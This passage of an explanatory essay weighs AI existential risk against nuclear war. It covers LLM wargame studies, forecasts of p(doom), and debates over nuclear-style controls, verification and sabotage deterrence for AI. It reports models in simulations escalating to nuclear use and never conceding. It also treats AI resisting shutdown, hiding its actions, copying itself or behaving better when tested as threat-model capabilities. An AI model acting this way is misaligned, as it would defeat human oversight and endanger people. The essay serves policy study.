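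All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two were caused by a rule in the game that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the results count these two as the models' behaviour. Payne says in the text which ones were accidents, but includes them in the summary of how often each model crossed each threshold.

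Two other findings are harder to dismiss. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), the wargamers League and Dawson ran a similar test and got a different result. Their AI players described their moves freely and set their own aims, and they found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even when one side was given more tactical weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie had blamed escalation on the models' training text, which contains a lot of deterrence theory and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the rules of the game instead, but admit that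 a few runs of each version are not enough to be sure.

RUSI, a British defence institute, also argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that abstract games like Payne's offer little insight into how a real crisis would escalate. In a larger test, reported in Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026), the company and the think tank CSIS put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight leading models and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate, the models recommended a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time. They did so in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but 10% when advising the United States. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

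Results that depend this much on the model, the country and the wording are very weak evidence about the chance of a real nuclear war. They are better evidence against treating any one model's advice as a considered opinion. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more. Human advisers are inconsistent too, but a general whose advice on a nuclear strike changed from one briefing to the next would probably be dismissed.

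### Estimates that cover both dangers

Few sources give a probability for both AI and nuclear war. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave both in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. For each danger, the table gives the median answers of the superforecasters and of the specialists who work on that danger.

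| Source | Outcome | From AI | From nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |

Everyone in the table thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The tournament's superforecasters and specialists both thought it about five times as likely, although the specialists' estimates of both risks were roughly eight times higher. Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, while specialists thought AI more likely. Ord's figures for AI and nuclear war are further apart than anyone else's, partly because he also counts futures in which people survive without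 any prospect of recovery.

The tournament's results are old by the standards of AI, since it ended just before the release of ChatGPT. A 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues is also old. In it, 36% of the language researchers who answered found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though someone could agree with that while thinking the chance was one in a thousand. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters about the chance of a nuclear war that killed more than ten million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%.

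In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The most accurate short-term forecasters did not hold noticeably different views about extinction from the rest, so the check does not show that either group underestimated the danger and gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term numbers.

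Newer estimates of the probability of doom, called p(doom), mostly come from individuals. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

| Person | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | about 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and company founder | no number, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

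These estimates cover different outcomes. Some people mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and most give no date. Evan Hubinger was more specific that same week, when he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The list also consists of people whom journalists ask because their views are well known. It shows how widely prominent people differ, but an average of their estimates would be meaningless.

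### The risk today and the risk later

The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 doesn't show when before then the danger would arise. Somebody could start a nuclear war today. But Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current AI systems incapable of causing a loss of control, because they would have to become much better at planning on their own, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

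METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave a more detailed judgement in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models as of July carried a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned aims. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to their training or the company's safeguards. It also called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk.

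For the next year or so, nuclear war is very probably the greater danger. This comparison becomes less reassuring as models improve, because their limited ability was METR's main reason for calm. People who fear AI expect its yearly risk to start near zero and climb, while the yearly risk of nuclear war may rise or fall with politics.

### An expected-deaths calculation

One common way to combine scale and likelihood is to multiply them:

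expected deaths = probability × number of deaths

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance by 2100 of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people. The expected deaths are 0.01 × 5 billion, or 50 million. Extinction would kill all of today's 8.2 billion people. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI gives 0.0038 × 8.2 billion, or about 31 million expected deaths, which makes nuclear war the greater danger. The specialists' 3% gives about 246 million, roughly five times the expected deaths from nuclear war.

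AI ranks above nuclear war in expected deaths once its chance of causing extinction passes about 0.6%. The ranking also depends on the nuclear estimate. If the chance of that war were 5%, its expected deaths would be 250 million, about the same as AI's on the specialists' estimate. The ranking therefore depends on whether the chance of extinction from AI is closer to 0.4% or 3%, and nobody can tell those apart with any confidence.

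The sum also includes only people alive now. Anyone who gives future generations as much weight as Parfit and Bostrom do will rank AI as the greater danger in every row of the tournament's extinction figures. Without that weight, the two dangers are close enough that their ranking depends on which figures are used.

### Probabilities without a record

Critics object to using numbers like these in calculations at all. A life insurer can estimate the chance that a 60-year-old will die this year from how many earlier 60-year-olds died within a year. No one has yet built superintelligence, so there are no past cases on which to base a similar estimate.

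There has been no nuclear attack in the 81 years since August 1945. If the risk had been 3.7% a year, the probability of going that long without an attack would have been 0.963⁸¹, or about 5%, so a much higher risk is hard to believe. A risk of 0.1% a year fits the record easily. Over the 74 years to 2100, a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 7% and one of 3.7% to about 94%, and the record is too short to show which is closer to the truth. Near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, are further evidence, though people disagree about how close they came to nuclear war.

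Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Neither is possible for extinction by AI, so the estimates are personal hunches expressed as numbers. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't make them much more reliable. Someone who always says 1% when the true probability is one in a million overstates the danger ten-thousandfold, but loses almost no points in a forecasting tournament because the events almost never happen.

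Some of the people who estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe doubt such estimates themselves. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess". Vermeer's team distrusted forecasts for the same reason, so they studied what AI would need in order to cause extinction instead of how likely extinction was.

The best argument for keeping rough numbers in the discussion is that a government still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, and spending nothing amounts to treating the probability as close to zero. This does not justify treating the difference between 10% and 20% as meaningful. An estimate is most useful when it comes with reasons that other people can check, and those reasons are more informative than the number itself.

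### Why experts disagree

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost nothing to 99.99%, a wider range than we should see if they all had the same evidence and reasoned well. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they tended to hold one of two sets of beliefs. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

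The survey respondents who worried least about AI were also the least familiar with the arguments that it is dangerous. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the basis of the argument that AI would resist shutdown, or knew only the name. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help, but it could also be that people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. There was some agreement among respondents, 77% of whom thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a single fellowship programme.

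*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined where the arguments diverge by using language models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast, which features interviews with scientists and technologists. It sorted each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. When it paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs.

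The opposing sides seldom disagreed about current facts, and their disputes over existential risk were mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe the present state of AI in much the same way, but they differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep up, as spam filters did with spam, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but they have hours to explain their views.

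Discussion does not seem to narrow the disagreement much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical study each other's arguments for about two months. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. The most promising was a finding by METR or a similar body that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would have closed the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

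The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other drastic decline in humanity's condition in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics thought that AI would take much longer than a century to become that dangerous, not that it was safe.

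## Whether nuclear controls suit AI

Even if AI were certain to become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments might be unable to control it in the same way, because how much harm a technology can do doesn't determine how easily it can be restricted. A new virus could kill more people than any single warhead, yet a small laboratory can grow one, whereas enriching uranium for a bomb takes a factory.

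People on both sides of the debate tend to treat whether AI is an existential threat and whether nuclear controls suit it as one question. In their 2023 Chatham House comment, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argue both that there is no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI and that nuclear inspection methods would fail on software. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, and the world would then be in worse trouble. Afina and Lewis also overstate the nuclear danger, writing that fewer than 100 warheads could destroy the conditions for human habitation. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimate that a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized warheads would cause a terrible famine but leave most of the world with food.

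Governments accept intrusive inspection only of things they fear, so disagreement about how dangerous AI is makes any control harder to agree on.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. Hatz excluded those that mentioned the analogy without examining a nuclear case, those that made no recommendations, and those whose only proposal was that existing law should cover AI weapons. The remaining 43 works fall into four problem areas.

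- **Early development.** These studies cover the years from the discovery of fission to the failed plans for international control. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got secrets out of even Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build something powerful, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.
- **Strategy between rival powers.** One model combines an arms race with a patent race. In it, safety research can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
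- **International institutions and treaties.** The IAEA is the usual model here, and most of the studies that discuss it also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This is the newest area and the most optimistic. Its authors borrow from the rules for reactors, aircraft and medicines.

The studies compare AI with nuclear technology because both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could do vast harm. They also identify the same main differences. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead it, outsiders can hardly monitor it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a consensus about its dangers.

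Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely similar. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, warns against approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered some. Hatz's selection of studies favours this conclusion, because the search was for works that draw lessons from nuclear history. The argument is still sound, but it supports the analogy only as a way of thinking. Whether a particular nuclear control would work on AI depends on how that control works.

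### How nuclear control works

In 1946 Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspection could restrain countries that ran their own uranium plants. The system governments later built relies on inspection anyway, and it works reasonably well because bombs need rare materials.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while bombs use about 90%. Enriching uranium to that level takes a plant full of centrifuges. A country that uses plutonium instead has to extract it from spent reactor fuel behind heavy shielding. Both materials leave traces that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab.

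The need for these plants creates a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel but agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material, called safeguards, are largely bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

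Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 507 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for, because of either measurement error or theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

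Afina and Lewis judge this record extraordinarily successful. The main exception was Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Inspectors found North Korea's violation, but the country built bombs anyway.

The political half of the system is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. In return, members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty helped keep the number down, as did alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

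Each part of this system has a possible AI counterpart, and each match is imperfect.

| Nuclear control | Possible AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material: enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Companies sell chips in huge numbers for ordinary uses |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centres | An observer can see the building but not what it computes |
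| Accounting for material | A register of chips and records of training runs | A finished model can leave without any chip moving |
| The line between reactor fuel and bomb fuel | A limit on the size of a training run, or on what a model can do | The same model can help a chemist and a poisoner |
| Peaceful technology in return for giving up the bomb | AI services in return for giving up the most advanced development | Countries want for their economies the thing they would give up |

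### Chips as the uranium of AI

In some respects chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries mine uranium, but AI Frontiers reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Chips also go out of date within years, while plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. A government that controls the supply therefore regains some influence with each new generation of chips.

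Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips as they track uranium, and to guard the weights of powerful models. In "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, Cullen O'Keefe proposes that a group of countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips from countries that don't join.

In their AI Frontiers essay against non-proliferation, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reply that the nuclear system is "an export cartel on nuclear materials", and that a cartel needs something nobody can obtain elsewhere. They expect Chinese firms to make advanced chips eventually, and cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China. In December 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing his company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's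 Senate testimony*. A customer can also rent chips in another country without importing any, whereas anyone building a uranium bomb must have the uranium itself.

Model weights are a more basic problem because anyone who copies them has the finished product and can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Better security could protect secret weights, but it cannot recall weights that have already been published.

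Cheaper training weakens chip controls more slowly. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10²⁶ calculations, and that an advanced chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. Then 30,000 chips would need

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen that fast. If the trend in computing continued, developers who needed 30,000 chips to train a model could train an equally capable one in the same time with 3,750 of the same chips after two years, and with about 470 after four.

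Chip controls are therefore better at slowing the development of the most advanced AI than at keeping any particular ability out of reach. They are a suitable response to the fear of superintelligence if building it takes enormous computing power. They only delay access to a skill such as designing pathogens. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country a temporary lead, but they think what matters is how the country uses that time.

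### Whether anyone could verify an agreement

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that the nuclear analogy fails on the most important point, whether outsiders can detect misuse. Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former official at the US Department of Energy, ranks technologies by how easy that is. Nuclear weapons are at one end, because satellites can spot the plants and seismometers can pick up the tests. Biological weapons are in the middle, because they leave some signs. Someone has to order DNA and run trials on animals or people, and a government planning an attack might first vaccinate its own citizens. Koonin puts AI at the far end, because a computer cluster that is training a model looks the same from outside as one that is forecasting the weather. He adds that building a capable system takes only "a credit card and a cloud account."

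That is true of small models but much less so of the most powerful ones. A cluster of 30,000 advanced chips draws roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes, and the largest clusters are many times bigger. Such buildings are hard to hide, but an agreement would still depend on letting inspectors in, because what happens inside is easy to conceal.

In 2023 Mauricio Baker studied how countries had verified three types of nuclear agreement. As Hatz reports, Baker concluded that countries could reduce AI's verification problems to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed, if they focused on hardware and prepared in advance. The preparations included a way to check chips without exposing a company's secrets, and a partial inspection system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will.

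Yonadav Shavit proposed one such method the same year. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, repeat a short stretch of the training from the record, and see whether the result matched the snapshot. They would not need to examine every chip:

chance of catching a violation = 1 − (1 − share of chips used secretly)^(number of chips checked)

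If a developer used 1% of its chips for a banned project, checking 300 chips at random would find at least one of those used for the project about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that inspectors know about every chip, so Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues later described six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Because the approaches overlap, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined cheat. The case that AI verification is manageable therefore rests on designs, without the decades of practice that nuclear inspectors have.

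A treaty's terms also affect how easy it is to check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Finding any such missile proved a violation, so inspectors did not have to judge which ones were dangerous. Similarly, a limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on "dangerous" models. But as training became cheaper, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered thousands of ordinary businesses.

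### An IAEA for AI

Altman and Guterres proposed an international agency in 2023, and more public figures have since cited the nuclear precedent. In September, a candidate for Guterres's job called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to lead the agency that inspects chemical weapons sites, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. In November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Nuclear controls took longer to set up. The IAEA opened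 twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect thirteen years after that.

The usual objection to nuclear-style controls on AI is that software spreads too easily. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI equivalent of the IAEA is unlikely for this reason. A less familiar difficulty is that the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only where they choose. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect countries that are behind in AI but exempt the United States and China from compulsory inspection, even though a superintelligence would most probably appear there. For those two countries, the treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles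 are a better precedent.

Koonin doubts that such a treaty would last. He argues that countries keep agreements that require little sacrifice, but AI brings military and economic power, so the temptation to cheat would grow as AI improved. Democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional. Like Hinton, he thinks AI is harder to give up than a weapon, because a government that held it back would have to answer to doctors, farmers and patients.

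This is a strong case against stopping AI in general, but a weaker one against limiting only the largest training runs, since doctors could keep using the models they already have. Koonin's point about cheating also applied to the Soviet Union, but American governments signed arms treaties with it once they could check its compliance.

The two superpowers also had a reason to agree on nuclear controls. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each could destroy the other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

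Horowitz and Kahn point to another obstacle. Even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, so a treaty can aim to keep most countries from having any. But the value of AI rises by degrees, and every country already has some AI. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be different if whoever built it first gained a lasting advantage.

Several critics would drop the inspections but keep some international role. Afina and Lewis suggest a scientific body like the UN's climate panel. Klyman and Piliero would limit behaviour instead of technology. In the 1970s the Americans and Soviets agreed to warn each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres, and governments could give similar notice of large training runs. Koonin favours narrow bans on uses with few benefits, such as AI built to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear forces. These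 measures would be easier to agree on than a new IAEA, but none would stop a country from building superintelligence.

### Licences modelled on reactor safety

A government can introduce licensing without other governments' consent. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is both more urgent and harder than creating international frameworks, and should come first.

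Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds one helpful. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Similarly, the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might harm millions of people, though the harm would come later, through those who misuse it. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision. A company's own board may not be much of a check. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Licensing would require someone outside the company to agree to the release as well.

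To license a reactor, the operator must show that its risk stays below a set level, a principle that some of the studies in Hatz's review call "affirmative safety". Engineers calculate this risk by combining the failure rates of parts. If a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start one time in 100, the plant loses both about once in 10,000 years, provided the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011 they were not, because one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

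AI developers cannot make this calculation, because nobody has failure rates for the parts of a model, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A regulator could refuse a licence until somebody can make it. This would follow nuclear practice, but it would amount to a halt on the most advanced models. Some nuclear rules would work sooner. Regulators could list in advance the incidents that companies must report. Lawmakers could also copy nuclear liability law, which makes reactor operators insure against accidents. That law caps what operators owe, however, so the public still bears part of the risk.

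Koonin objects that AI companies could escape a strict regulator by moving abroad or publishing their models. Banks submit to supervision because they need a charter and access to the central bank. However, the leading AI companies also depend on American data centres, chips and customers, which they would find hard to move. Koonin would require the companies to keep detailed safety records for a government body to examine, and would let that body order changes before a problem became a crisis. He opposes requiring approval before release, which an American executive order of June 2026 also ruled out.

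### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Inspections and licences need cooperation from the people they restrict. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of control that works without that cooperation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other. Rivals would foresee this and sabotage the project rather than submit. They might begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither gains by racing, and both have a reason to negotiate.

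In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

| Nuclear deterrence relies on | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line, the launch of a missile | Progress is gradual, so no single step obviously justifies an attack | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague threats can also deter |
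| Warning of an attack | Rivals may hide data centres or misjudge how good a system is | The largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily |
| Knowing who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The risk of sabotage deters, whoever carries it out |
| Retaliation that is almost sure to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild | The aim is to disrupt a project early, and delay alone is useful |

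Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM should not have to meet every condition of nuclear deterrence, since it involves striking before a rival succeeds instead of retaliating afterwards. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison also raises doubts. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack led Iraq to begin a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. A government whose data centre had been sabotaged might likewise hide the next one.

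The target might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat would deter nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create such dangers anyway, and that agreeing on the steps of escalation would reduce them.

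Both sides would also need accurate intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage harmless work by mistake. Suppose a spy agency watches 50 large data centres, one of which has made such a breakthrough, and judges each correctly 90% of the time. It will probably identify that one, but it will also wrongly flag about five of the others.

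*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM, the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, would require security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage the projects. Few companies could provide both at once. Even MIRI, which strongly fears superintelligence, expects the scheme to fail. Its *Refining MAIM* accepts the scheme's picture of the rivalry but finds the red lines unclear and hard to monitor.

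*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods would let smaller projects reach the same point. It adds that the delay could still leave more time to solve technical problems. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a stopgap for some years, until countries can check on one another properly. They mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and chips that report their location. Even deterrence by sabotage would therefore eventually need the kind of verification tools that Baker and colleagues say nobody has finished building.

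## Which framing governments have adopted, and why

People who agree about what AI can do may want very different laws because they disagree about what kind of technology it is. Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim illustrate this with a cyberattack in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 Federation of American Scientists booklet for policymakers, written for a joint project with the Future of Life Institute. An attacker has to study a target, find a weakness and write code that exploits it. AI makes each step faster and cheaper, so people who already wanted to attack a power company need less skill and can try many companies at once. Networks depend on one another, so a small break-in can cause a large failure. In a crisis, one government might mistake it for an attack by another.

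People who think AI is mostly hype would call this threat overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology would expect defensive software to spread and make the problem manageable over the next couple of decades. Those who expect superintelligence would fear that AI systems will soon carry out sophisticated attacks beyond human control, and would want a "revolutionary regulatory approach".

The hype reading is compatible with different policies. Reddie and his colleagues cite Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* as an example of that reading, yet Hanna wants strict rules for the AI that companies already sell. Reddie and his colleagues intend their own recommendations to make sense on any reading. They suggest tracking a few early-warning signs, such as how much AI contributes to AI research, and deciding in advance what response each would trigger. They also suggest asking anyone who proposes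 a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether it would arrive in time to act on.

Most governments have treated AI as a normal technology that is also useful for weapons and hacking. Some official texts mention loss of control, but none in the table below mentions extinction. The policy closest to nuclear non-proliferation is the American limit on chip exports, which is aimed at China and does not restrict what American companies build.

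### What the official texts call the danger

| Text | Name for the danger | What anyone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Serious risks to security and public health, including AI that evades human control | Developers report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing binding |
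| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Systemic risk" | Makers of the largest models test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, or pay fines |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, effects on work and energy use | Nothing binding |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
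| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | AI that is insecure or untrustworthy | Nothing binding |
| President Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Mainly cyberattacks | Federal agencies set up a voluntary review of new models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems unintentionally | Six companies promise checks and audits, with no legal penalty |

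Governments came closest to the extinction statement at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England. A week earlier, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a milder declaration (UK government, 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*). In it, they discussed housing, jobs, privacy and bias before the most advanced models. They attributed the possible catastrophe to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control", and they promised to share research and, "as appropriate", to act.

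Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, used "existential" in a different sense while in London for the summit. She described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" The existential and societal framings were therefore already competing at the summit, and the declaration covers both.

EU lawmakers also combined the two framings, but in a binding law. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 30,000 advanced chips would pass that threshold in just under ten days, so the rule covers many ordinary commercial models as well as any future superintelligence.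 A code of practice published in July 2025 names four risks that developers who sign it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. European regulation therefore covers loss of control without calling it existential.

The summits' names changed along with their contents. The 2023 meeting was the AI Safety Summit, the Paris meeting of February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the new American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help established companies, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said AI would never replace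 human beings.

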